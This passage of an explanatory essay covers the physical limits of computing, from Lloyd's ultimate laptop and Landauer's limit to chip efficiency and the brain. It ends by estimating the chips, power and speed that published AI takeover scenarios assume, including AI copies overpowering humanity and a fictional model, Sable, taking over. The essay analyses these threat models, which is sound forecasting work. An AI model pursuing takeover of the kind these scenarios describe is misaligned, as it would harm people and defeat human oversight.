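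For the memory, Lloyd did not simply take the Bekenstein bound, which gives a maximum without describing any system that reaches it. He calculated how much entropy a kilogram's worth of energy can have in a litre, with a method that cosmologists use for the early universe. The entropy is highest when the matter has turned into a hot gas of light particles, chiefly photons. The energy of a photon gas with volume *V* and temperature *T* is

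*E* = π²*V*(*kT*)⁴/(15ħ³*c*³).

For a kilogram's energy in a litre, this gives a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, nearly 40 times that of the Sun's centre. The entropy of such a gas is 4*E*/3*T*, or 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. One bit corresponds to an entropy of *k* ln 2, about 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so the laptop can hold 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

Including other light particles, such as neutrinos, would raise the figure only slightly. The entropy grows with the fourth root of the number of kinds of particle, so 10,000 times as many kinds would give only ten times the memory.

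Lloyd's figure is about 10^-11 of the Bekenstein bound. The entropy of radiation grows as (*RE*)^(3/4), while the bound grows as *RE*, so radiation falls further below the bound as *RE* increases. Page expects that when *RE* is large, hot radiation has nearly the highest entropy possible for massless particles that don't interact. If so, a kilogram in a litre can realistically store at most about 10^31 bits, far below the Bekenstein bound of 10^42.

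### Why the laptop would be highly parallel

Dividing the laptop's speed by its memory gives about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second for each bit. Light takes 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the laptop's ten-centimetre width, long enough for each bit to flip about ten billion times. A step that needs information from the far side would have to wait for billions of steps, so the laptop could work at full speed only on problems that split into many nearly independent parts.

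Input and output have a similar limit. Lloyd imagines all the bits leaving the litre at the speed of light, which gives a maximum of roughly 10^41 bits per second. The laptop could empty its memory in less than a nanosecond, but it would perform about ten billion operations for every bit it sent out.

Making the computer smaller shortens the distance signals travel. It also reduces the memory available for the same energy, so each bit has more energy and flips faster. Signal times shrink more than flip times, so a compressed computer is better at problems in which each step depends on the one before. Lloyd shows that the number of times a bit can flip while a signal crosses the computer is proportional to the computer's radius times its energy (*RE*), divided by its entropy. A computer far below the Bekenstein bound, which is the maximum entropy for a given radius and energy, is therefore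 highly parallel, and only a computer at the bound can be fully serial.

### Lloyd's reasons for doubting that anyone can build it

A computer has to correct its errors. By Landauer's limit, getting rid of the erroneous bits produces heat, which has to leave through the computer's surface. Lloyd assumes that the laptop sheds these bits as thermal radiation at the temperature of its memory. A litre cube at 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin can radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so it would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion operations.

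Even with so few errors, the laptop would radiate 4.04 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. It would also have to take in energy at the same rate, equivalent to several times its mass every nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run below the maximum speed that the laws of physics allow.

The laptop would also be hard to contain and control. Lloyd acknowledged its "packaging problems" in his 2001 talk, since switching it on could destroy Boston. The calculation also assumes that the laptop is always in one exactly known state, although from outside it would look like a plasma at a billion degrees. Existing quantum computers run at low energies and temperatures because that makes their parts easier to control.

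The laptop must also convert all its matter into energy. Ordinary nuclear reactions can't do this, because they conserve baryon number, which is essentially the number of protons and neutrons. Hydrogen fusion releases less than 1% of the mass as energy. Lloyd allows baryon number to change, reasoning that black holes could form and evaporate inside the computer without conserving it.

Lloyd gives an example of matter processing information under extreme conditions. When two heavy nuclei collide in an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, they perform about 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits within 10^-25 seconds. Physicists can influence this "computation" by preparing the nuclei differently, but it calculates only the outcome of the collision. Most systems with controllable interactions can in principle run any program, but it is not known whether anyone could make matter do so at such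 energies.

### The ordinary-matter version

Lloyd also describes a less extreme computer that keeps its atoms intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10^25 nuclei, and each could store one bit, as single atoms and nuclei already do in quantum computers. If the atoms perform logic through the electric and magnetic forces between them, each bit can take part in about 10^15 operations per second. The total is about 10^40 operations per second, which is ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop and about 22 orders above an H100.

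The rate of 10^15 comes from the strength of the electric force. Lloyd calculates that a gate based on the force between two charged particles takes about 215 times as long to operate as light takes to travel between them, whatever the distance. The earlier figure of 10^43 gates per second for a kilogram of silicon is based on gates as fast as light. Dividing it by 215 gives about 5 × 10^40 gates per second, close to Lloyd's estimate.

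This version has about a millionth of the ultimate laptop's memory and one ten-billionth of its speed. Lloyd therefore thinks engineers may find the memory limit easier to approach than the speed limit. They would still have to get the data in and out. Reading 10^23 bits, about what a few grams of matter could hold at one bit per atom, would take thousands of years at 10^12 bits per second.

### The black-hole version

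Compressing the kilogram as far as possible turns it into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. Its energy is unchanged, so the maximum speed is still 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its surface area sets its memory at 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5,000 terabytes, which is exactly the Bekenstein bound for an object of that size and energy. A signal can travel around the hole in less time than a bit takes to flip, so the computation is fully serial.

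| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Memory (bits) | Flips per bit while light crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate laptop, one litre | 5 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 | 10^10 |
| Ordinary matter, about one litre | 10^40 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^5 |
| Black hole | 5 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^16 | less than 1 |

Such a small black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. To use it as a computer, you would encode the program and data in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from its radiation. This works only if the radiation preserves the information that went in, which physicists still disputed when Lloyd wrote.

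Twenty-five years later, Lloyd and Michele Reilly assume in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that the information survives, but they call error correction "physically intractable" even for very small black holes. A black hole performs vastly more operations in its lifetime than it has bits in which to store the resulting errors. With a one-kilogram black hole, the computation could tolerate only about one error in 10^15 operations. Reading the answer may be equally intractable, because a black hole scrambles information so thoroughly that recovering it could be like breaking a strong cipher.

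### Hsu's bound

Lloyd fixed the mass of the computer at one kilogram. If the size is fixed instead, adding mass raises the speed limit until the computer collapses into a black hole. In *Physical limits on information processing*, Hsu combines the Margolus–Levitin theorem with the hoop conjecture. According to the conjecture, the most energy an object can have without collapsing is proportional to its width. Since the maximum speed is proportional to energy, it is also proportional to width. A computer with a thousand times the volume is only ten times as wide, so its maximum speed is only ten times as high.

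In Planck units, which are built from the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant, Hsu's bound on the rate of computation is the cube root of the computer's volume. A one-litre computer ten centimetres across is 6 × 10^33 Planck lengths wide, so it could perform at most that many operations in each Planck time of 5 × 10^-44 seconds. This is about 10^77 operations per second, ignoring factors of order one. To come near this rate, the computer would have to contain about seven times the mass of the Earth.

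Gravity limits memory in a similar way. Hsu cites a result by the physicist Gerard 't Hooft that the entropy of matter on the verge of collapsing into a black hole grows only as the ¾ power of its surface area. For a litre, this gives roughly 10^51 bits, far below the holographic bound of 7 × 10^67 bits, which only a black hole reaches.

Neither gravitational limit matters for a computer with the density of everyday materials until it is astronomically large. A ball as dense as water would become a black hole at a radius of about 4 × 10^11 metres, roughly the distance from the Sun to the asteroid belt. For a smaller ball of that density, the limit on computing speed set by its mass-energy is lower than Hsu's bound.

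## How little energy can a computation use?

The limits on speed and memory depend on how much energy a computer holds. Landauer's limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, is the least energy a computer can give off as heat when it erases a bit. Today's chips are much closer to this limit than to Lloyd's limit on speed.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Consider a memory that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. With two possible states, it has an entropy of *k* ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so

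*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives this derivation and extends it to unreliable resets. If a reset works with probability *p*, the minimum energy is *kT*[ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]. A reset that fails one time in twenty can therefore use 29% less energy than a perfectly reliable one.

At room temperature (300 kelvin) the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. A colder computer has a lower limit, but if a refrigerator has to pump its heat into a warmer room, the energy the refrigerator uses brings the total back up to at least *kT* ln 2 at the room's temperature.

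Frank, in *Physical Limits of Computing*, traces the limit to the reversibility of the laws of physics. In a closed system, two different pasts never lead to exactly the same present, so a reset can only move the difference between a 0 and a 1 into the surroundings. But if the computer has another record of the bit's value, it can clear the bit without dissipating energy by reversing the operation that wrote it, which Frank calls "uncomputing".

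Landauer's limit also resolves an old puzzle. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones through a tiny door, creating a temperature difference without doing any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, recount Charles Bennett's answer. The demon has to remember what it learns about the molecules, and erasing that memory takes at least as much work as the sorting made available. Most physicists accept this, but some have kept objecting, so experimenters set out to test the limit directly.

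### Experiments that approached the limit

The heat from one erasure is too small to measure easily, so experimenters track a tiny object in a known field of force and calculate the energy from its path. In the first test, in 2012, Bérut and colleagues used a glass bead two micrometres wide, in water, as the bit. A laser held it in one of two traps about a micrometre apart, the left one for 0 and the right one for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, moved the water so that drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. They reported that the average heat approached Landauer's limit as the erasures became slower, although at most about 95% of the erasures succeeded.

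Jun and colleagues achieved complete erasure by using electric forces on a smaller particle. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure, they found that it takes 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* of energy, compared with a predicted 0.69 *kT*. In a control experiment, they raised and lowered the barrier without pushing the particle to either side, which erased nothing and used only 0.05 *kT*. Single runs sometimes used less energy than the limit, which applies only to the average. The average excess over the limit was inversely proportional to the time taken. By their figures, getting within 10% of the limit would take about five minutes per bit.

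Other teams have tested other kinds of bit, including the nanomagnets in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014). Some newer memories are much faster. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) use a tiny vibrating lever that can get within 1% of the limit in about a fifth of a second. In much faster erasures the heat has no time to escape, so the memory warms up and the minimum work rises from 0.69 *kT* to 1 *kT*, plus an amount that grows as the erasure gets shorter. The team trained a neural network to find better ways of driving the lever, which cut the work for an erasure lasting about a millisecond to a quarter of what it had been. Erasing a quantum memory can take more energy still if the erased state is a superposition of different energies, according to a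 review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025).

Ordinary computer memory can't reach the limit at any speed. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), Shimizu, Chida and colleagues counted single electrons in a silicon cell of the type most computers use for main memory. Unlike the glass bead, which can rest in either of two traps, the charge on a capacitor has only one resting level for a given voltage. A stored bit is therefore out of balance from the start, and the cell loses energy as heat when the charge relaxes. The cell also released more heat when the team required fewer errors. Most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors, so the team expects the same problem throughout modern electronics.

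### Why real gates spend far more

Computers need more energy than Landauer's limit of *kT* ln 2 partly because random thermal motion can flip a bit by accident. The chance of a fluctuation of energy *E* is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), so a barrier of only *kT* ln 2 would fail half the time. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.8 billion clock cycles a second, which gives about 5 × 10^27 opportunities for error a year. Limiting it to one error a year takes a barrier of about 64 *kT*, roughly ninety times Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues similarly allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability.

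A chip could in principle recover the energy of the barrier, but switching quickly makes this difficult. Suddenly connecting a capacitor *C* to a supply of voltage *V* wastes ½*CV*² as heat, however small the resistance of the wire. If the voltage rises gradually over a time *t*, the loss falls to about (*RC*/*t*)*CV*², where *R* is the resistance. Ordinary chips switch suddenly, then drain the charge and lose the stored energy too.

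Wires add to the energy used, because they store charge too. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, and Ho and colleagues found that this barely changed between 2007 and 2022, even as transistors shrank. They estimate that the arithmetic in a 16-bit FLOP uses about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10^-13 joules). Fetching a single bit from external memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules, about as much as thirty of those operations.

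### FLOP per joule in 2026

Landauer's limit allows 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, so the maximum number of FLOP per joule is that figure divided by the number of bits each FLOP erases. Davidson and colleagues assume 10 bits, which gives a limit of about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. If a FLOP instead takes a thousand gates that each erase a bit, the limit is 3.5 × 10^17.

Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell chips, is a good example of the best hardware of 2026. Nvidia lists the chip's speed as 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 1.75 × 10^16 for 8-bit and 3.5 × 10^16 for 4-bit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power draw at roughly 1.8 kilowatts.

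| Number format | Rubin's FLOP per joule | Headroom at 10 erasures per FLOP | Headroom at 1,000 erasures per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 16 million | 160,000 |
| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10^12 | 3.6 million | 36,000 |
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1.8 million | 18,000 |

The lower erasure count is for 8-bit numbers and the higher one for 16-bit, so the best comparisons are 3.6 million and 160,000. A whole data centre is slightly less efficient than its chips. NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins work out to 1.4 × 10^13 4-bit FLOP per joule.

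Much of the recent improvement has come from using shorter numbers. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 from 2022. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, leading chips have been getting about 40% more energy efficient each year, but there is little or no room to shorten the numbers further.

### How much further ordinary chips can go

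Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, reached their estimate of a 200-fold improvement by adding up a chip's main energy costs. They left out leakage, the current that trickles through transistors even when they are off, after calculating that it could become negligible. That leaves the cost of switching transistors and the cost of charging wires:

energy per FLOP = *NQ* + *NCLV*².

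Here *N* is the number of transistors that switch in a 4-bit FLOP, with one wire for each, and *Q* is the heat released each time a transistor switches. *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire, *L* is the average length of a wire, and *V* is the voltage. The estimate uses ranges of 30 to 3,000 for *N*, 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules for *Q*, 12.5 to 190 nanometres for *L*, and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for *V*. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. In the middle of these ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP.

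Ho and colleagues then drew random values from the ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. They assumed that a 16-bit FLOP uses sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which gives a limit of 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Within one standard deviation, the limit ranges from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

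By the same estimate, chips could become about 130 times more efficient than Rubin for 16-bit numbers and 240 times for 4-bit. At 40% a year, either improvement would take around fifteen years. The estimate doesn't cover chips that send signals by light, compute inside the memory or recover their switching energy. For now, energy also costs buyers less than chips do. By Ho and colleagues' figures, five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth of the chip's 2023 price. If chips became much cheaper, the cost of energy would set a minimum price for computing.

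### Computing without erasing

Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can avoid erasure. The machine keeps a record of every step, so it never loses information. It then copies the answer to blank memory and runs the computation backwards, which clears the record and leaves only the input and the answer.

This roughly doubles the running time, and the record needs memory in proportion to the number of steps. Bennett later found a way to save memory by taking more time. The machine splits the program into two halves, computes the state at the midpoint, uses it to compute the final state, and then reverses the first half to clear the midpoint state from memory. That takes three half-runs instead of two. The machine can split each half in the same way, then each quarter, and so on. A program of 1,024 segments then takes 3^10 = 59,049 segment runs, about 58 times as many as an ordinary run,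 but the machine stores only about ten intermediate states at once. Splitting into four parts each time reduces the slowdown to a factor of about 16, with about fifteen stored states.

Takahashi and Hayashi show in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) that a reversible machine can record information while releasing almost no heat if its memory starts out set to zero. But preparing that memory also takes energy, and a calculation that leaves this out overstates the machine's efficiency.

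In hardware, the usual approach is adiabatic switching, which raises and lowers voltages gradually and returns the charge to a power supply that can reuse it. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, explains that this requires reversible logic because charge can return only along a conducting path, which exists only if the circuit uncomputes its state. Erasing a bit therefore dissipates the full switching energy, which is far more than Landauer's limit. Reversible circuits need extra lines and steps to clean up intermediate results. Their energy per operation is also roughly proportional to their speed, so halving the energy means running at about half the speed.

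Physicists know of no lower limit on the heat from a reversible gate. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have built adiabatic test chips. Frank and colleagues at MIT made four reversible chips between 1996 and 1999, including a 12-bit processor. Frank says nobody has proved whether large reversible machines can work below *kT* per operation. One unsolved problem is building a clock that recycles its own energy and still works as the machine grows. Another is leakage, because a chip that runs too slowly leaks more energy than it saves by switching gradually.

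The London start-up Vaire is trying to turn the idea into a product. In May 2025, the company said its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Its test chip, Ice River, which Frank helped develop, combines reversible logic with gentler voltage changes, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports that the chip cut power by around 30%, and Vaire's leaders call it a proof of concept. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had focused mostly on the first chip's energy-recycling resonator and kept the logic simple. A 30% cut in power makes a chip about 1.4 times as efficient, which is what ordinary chips gain in a year. Vaire nevertheless expects all computation to be reversible within 15 years.

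### The brain on the same scale

The human brain uses about 20 watts. Its efficiency in FLOP per joule is much less certain, because nobody knows how many FLOP/s it would take to match a brain. In one of his estimates, Carlsmith counts the signals crossing synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. If each signal is worth 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's preferred figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, but he gives up to a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime's learning at 10^24 FLOP, which is also about 10^15 FLOP/s over thirty years.

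Dividing the synapse estimates by 20 watts gives 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. At the low end, Rubin with 8-bit numbers is about 20 times as efficient as the brain. At Carlsmith's preferred figure, the brain is about 5 times as efficient as Rubin, and at the high end about 500 times. Anyone arguing that the brain's efficiency rules out a rapid takeoff has to account for this range of four orders of magnitude. Takahashi and Hayashi call the brain orders of magnitude more efficient than modern AI, but in FLOP per joule this is true only in the upper part of the range. The brain may have a larger advantage in how much it learns from each operation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a future model with 10^29 FLOP would take 100,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning.

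Landauer's limit rules out some of the highest estimates of how much computation the brain itself performs. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. That is enough for 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 10 erasures per FLOP, or 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 1,000. Imitating a brain could still take more FLOP/s than this, because a digital computer may need many steps to simulate one physical event. The top of the synapse range, 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, is almost the same as Ho and colleagues' limit of 4.7 × 10^15 for ordinary chips using 4-bit numbers. If both estimates are right, chips could roughly match the brain's efficiency without reversible computing.

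## How much computing, power and speed do takeover stories call for?

Estimates of the brain's computing power let us convert a number of chips into a number of minds. Most stories of AI takeover never attempt this, but four give enough figures to calculate with: an essay by Holden Karnofsky, the tale of an AI called Sable in a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the scenario *AI 2027*, and an essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. The relevant details are the chips the AIs run on, the electricity those chips draw, and how fast the AIs think.

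### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes, assumes AI that is no cleverer than people and asks whether it could win by weight of numbers. The figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates what future AI will need by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's preferred figure for a brain. Whoever trained the AI would still have the hardware afterwards and could use it to run copies:

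10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds = 317 million years.

If training took a year, the same chips could run 317 million copies for a year. If it took four months, it must have used three times as many chips, which could run 950 million copies for four months. Karnofsky rounds the result to several hundred million. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

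The story depends on the ratio between the computing power needed to train the AI and the computing power needed to run it, not on those comparisons. If both were ten times higher, the number of copies would stay the same, but if only running took more, the number would fall in proportion. Karnofsky chose inputs that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and notes that Cotra's central estimates would give even more copies at a later date.

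Doing 10^30 FLOP in a year takes 32 million H100s running at full 16-bit speed. Karnofsky expects the AI copies to earn money and rent more machines until there are billions of copies, but each additional billion copies would need another 100 million H100s.

### Sable's sixteen hours

In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a fictional company runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. Sable mostly reasons in vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers, instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written to accompany a video version of the story, collects the book's figures. Each chip produces a hundred vectors a second, so the total is

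100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds = 1.15 × 10^12 vectors.

The book rounds this to "over 1 trillion". By its calculation, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think that many words.

The quoted figures don't include the type of chip. If it is an H100 running at full 16-bit speed, the sixteen hours come to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over half the *AI 2027* figure for training GPT-4. Each vector then takes 10^13 FLOP. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each step of thought, one multiplication and one addition, so this would be enough for one step of a model with 5 trillion parameters.

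Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists an H100 server's power as 1,275 watts per chip and adds about 14% for the other computing equipment in the building. Sable's chips would therefore draw about 290 megawatts and use 4,650 megawatt-hours in sixteen hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost less than half a million dollars. With Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, the figures would rise to 420 megawatts and 6,700 megawatt-hours, but the same number of chips would do about two and a half times as much computing.

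In the book, the number of chips matters because of an invented "parallel scaling law", by which Sable thinks better the more machines it runs on. A company with a tenth of Sable's 200,000 chips would have a less capable Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the arrangement to 200,000 brains that share their memories. AI in Context dropped the scaling law from the video, along with the vectors and the trillion thoughts. There, Sable runs as many separate copies that reason in ordinary text, and AI in Context argues that improved versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

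Neither version depends on the figure of fourteen thousand years. The figure comes from counting a vector as one word and from an assumed speed of human thought. *AI 2027* puts that speed at ten words a second, three times the book's rate, at which a person would need about 5,500 years.

### The workforce in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its own research. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 at 30 times human speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed. In the ending that leads to a takeover, the Agent-4 copies reach 60 times human speed in October, and 400,000 copies of Agent-5 follow in November. The scenario has about a thousandth as many copies as Karnofsky's essay, but each one does the thinking of dozens of people. Multiplying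 copies by speed gives the equivalent of 6 million minds at human speed in March and 15 million in September.

Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's writers, worked out the hardware in a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). In it, OpenBrain uses about 6% of its chips to run the copies, equivalent to 400,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2027 and a million in the last. The workforce averages 300,000 copies producing 230 tokens a second each in the first quarter, and 600,000 copies producing 430 each in the last. These speeds are roughly 17 and 32 times that of human thought. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three-quarters of a word.

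A company can run fewer copies of a model to make each one faster. Dean illustrates this with a hypothetical 2027 chip that has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, fills 5 terabytes. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes are left for the copies' working notes. Each copy needs 25 gigabytes, so one chip can run 440 copies. The chip has to read all 16 terabytes to produce one token for every copy, so each copy gets 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips run 440,000 copies at about three times human speed.

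The company can make each copy faster by spreading the model over a group of ten chips and running only ten copies per group. The thousand chips then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, about a hundred times human speed. Each copy is 30 times faster than before, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so the total amount of thinking falls about fifteenfold.

Dean's calculation concerns memory, but the chips' processing speed is a tight constraint. At 2 FLOP per parameter, 300,000 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model need 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s to produce 230 tokens a second each. That is more than three times the 16-bit speed of 400,000 H100s, so the chips can run the copies at that rate only if they gain speed by using numbers with fewer bits. By the end of the year, the model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters, and the workforce needs about 10^21 FLOP/s.

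The story depends more on OpenBrain's total stock of chips than on the number of AI copies. For late 2027, Dean's summary gives a million copies, the detailed table 600,000 and the story 400,000, but the difference doesn't affect the plot. The first 200,000 copies make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research. Later, the company runs short of chips for experiments, which take 35% of its computing by the end of 2027, almost six times as much as running the AIs. Its total stock averages 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and 15 million in the last quarter, when the company draws about 10 gigawatts.

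After 2027, the scenario's main figures are about factories. By the end of 2028, American and Chinese industrial zones make a million robots a month, and their robot economy doubles in a year or less. The takeover happens in 2030.

Its writers at the AI Futures Project have since changed the scenario's dates more than its hardware. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that growth in computing was mostly on schedule. A possible exception was the largest training run, which they thought had not grown substantially since GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff later on, they moved takeoff from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then made the forecasts slightly earlier.

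Real companies are close to OpenBrain's figures. *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts in late 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts by Epoch AI's estimate, which is nearly the predicted power but 30% less computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and projects that their computing will roughly quadruple during the year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents, the amount Dean assigned to OpenBrain for early 2027.

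### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". As in Karnofsky's essay, the chips that trained the model are then used to run copies of it. Amodei puts the number of copies in the millions, which he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may limit its speed.

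The essay's next question is what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. A million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed are equivalent to 10 to 100 million people, so 50 million is a fair translation, but it already includes the speed. Fifty million copies that also think ten times as fast would be equivalent to 500 million people. At Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s per human equivalent, they would need 50 million H100s.

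Amodei's population of 50 million is an illustration, which he introduces with "say". The world already has several countries of about that size, and none could overpower all the rest. His imagined country is alarming because of its citizens' ability and speed. Ability has no unit, so speed is the only number the scenario depends on.

### What a copy costs to run

The stories assume similar amounts of computing per mind, except for Amodei's, which gives no figure. Sable's chips provide 10^14 FLOP/s for every ten vectors a second, which is human speed if one vector is equivalent to one word. Dean's 400,000 H100-equivalents support about 5 million minds at human speed, or 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s per mind. If Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s is far too low, the other two are as well.

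Critics have raised this objection since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o3, an early one, cost about $3,000 a task at its most expensive setting. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, close to what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. At that price, Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP would cost around $560 billion, which would pay for 190 million tasks at $3,000 each. Even if every task replaced a full day of somebody's work, this would amount to about 800,000 working years, reducing the army of 317 million to less than a million.

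Prices in 2026 are much less discouraging. Early in the year, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens written by Claude Opus 4.6. Thinking at human speed produces about 13 tokens a second, or 48,000 an hour, which costs $1.20. That rents six-tenths of an H100 for the hour, which provides at most 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, six times Karnofsky's figure. Part of the price is profit, and if the gross margin is 40% to 80%, a range Epoch AI uses in its estimates for Anthropic, the computing comes to between 1.2 and 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

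However, AI agents read much more than they write. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens read, so an agent that reads ten tokens for each one it writes costs three times as much as its written tokens alone, before any discount for text it has read recently. If one includes this reading and ignores the profit margin, each mind takes about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Karnofsky's hardware could then run about 18 million copies instead of 317 million.

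So the objection probably removes one order of magnitude, rather than the two or three that o3's price suggested. It also weakens as running costs fall. *AI 2027* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given ability drops about fiftyfold a year. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost about a dollar two years later. High running costs matter most in the first months of a new ability, when only the most expensive setting can reach it. The objection also partly double counts, because running many copies and letting one copy think for longer are two ways of using the same computing.

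A larger uncertainty is whether Opus 4.6 is a good stand-in for Karnofsky's AI, which can do anything a person working remotely can do. A model with that range might be bigger and cost more per token.

Karnofsky's training run of 10^30 FLOP is also far larger than any in *AI 2027*, where the biggest takes 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model needs about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s to think at human speed, so the compute used for that biggest training run could run 2.4 million copies for a year. That is less than a hundredth of Karnofsky's number of copies, mostly because the training run is smaller, so his figure of 10^30 FLOP for training is more doubtful than his 10^14 FLOP/s for running each copy.

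AI thinking speeds in 2026 are at the low end of what the stories assume. According to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, about four times the speed of human thought, and has a fast mode roughly 2.5 times quicker. The fast mode just reaches the bottom of Amodei's range, and is a little over half of Dean's average for early 2027 and about a third of the 30-fold speed in the story itself. These comparisons are rough, because a model may need more or fewer words than a person to reach the same answer.

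### Whether a takeover needs so many copies

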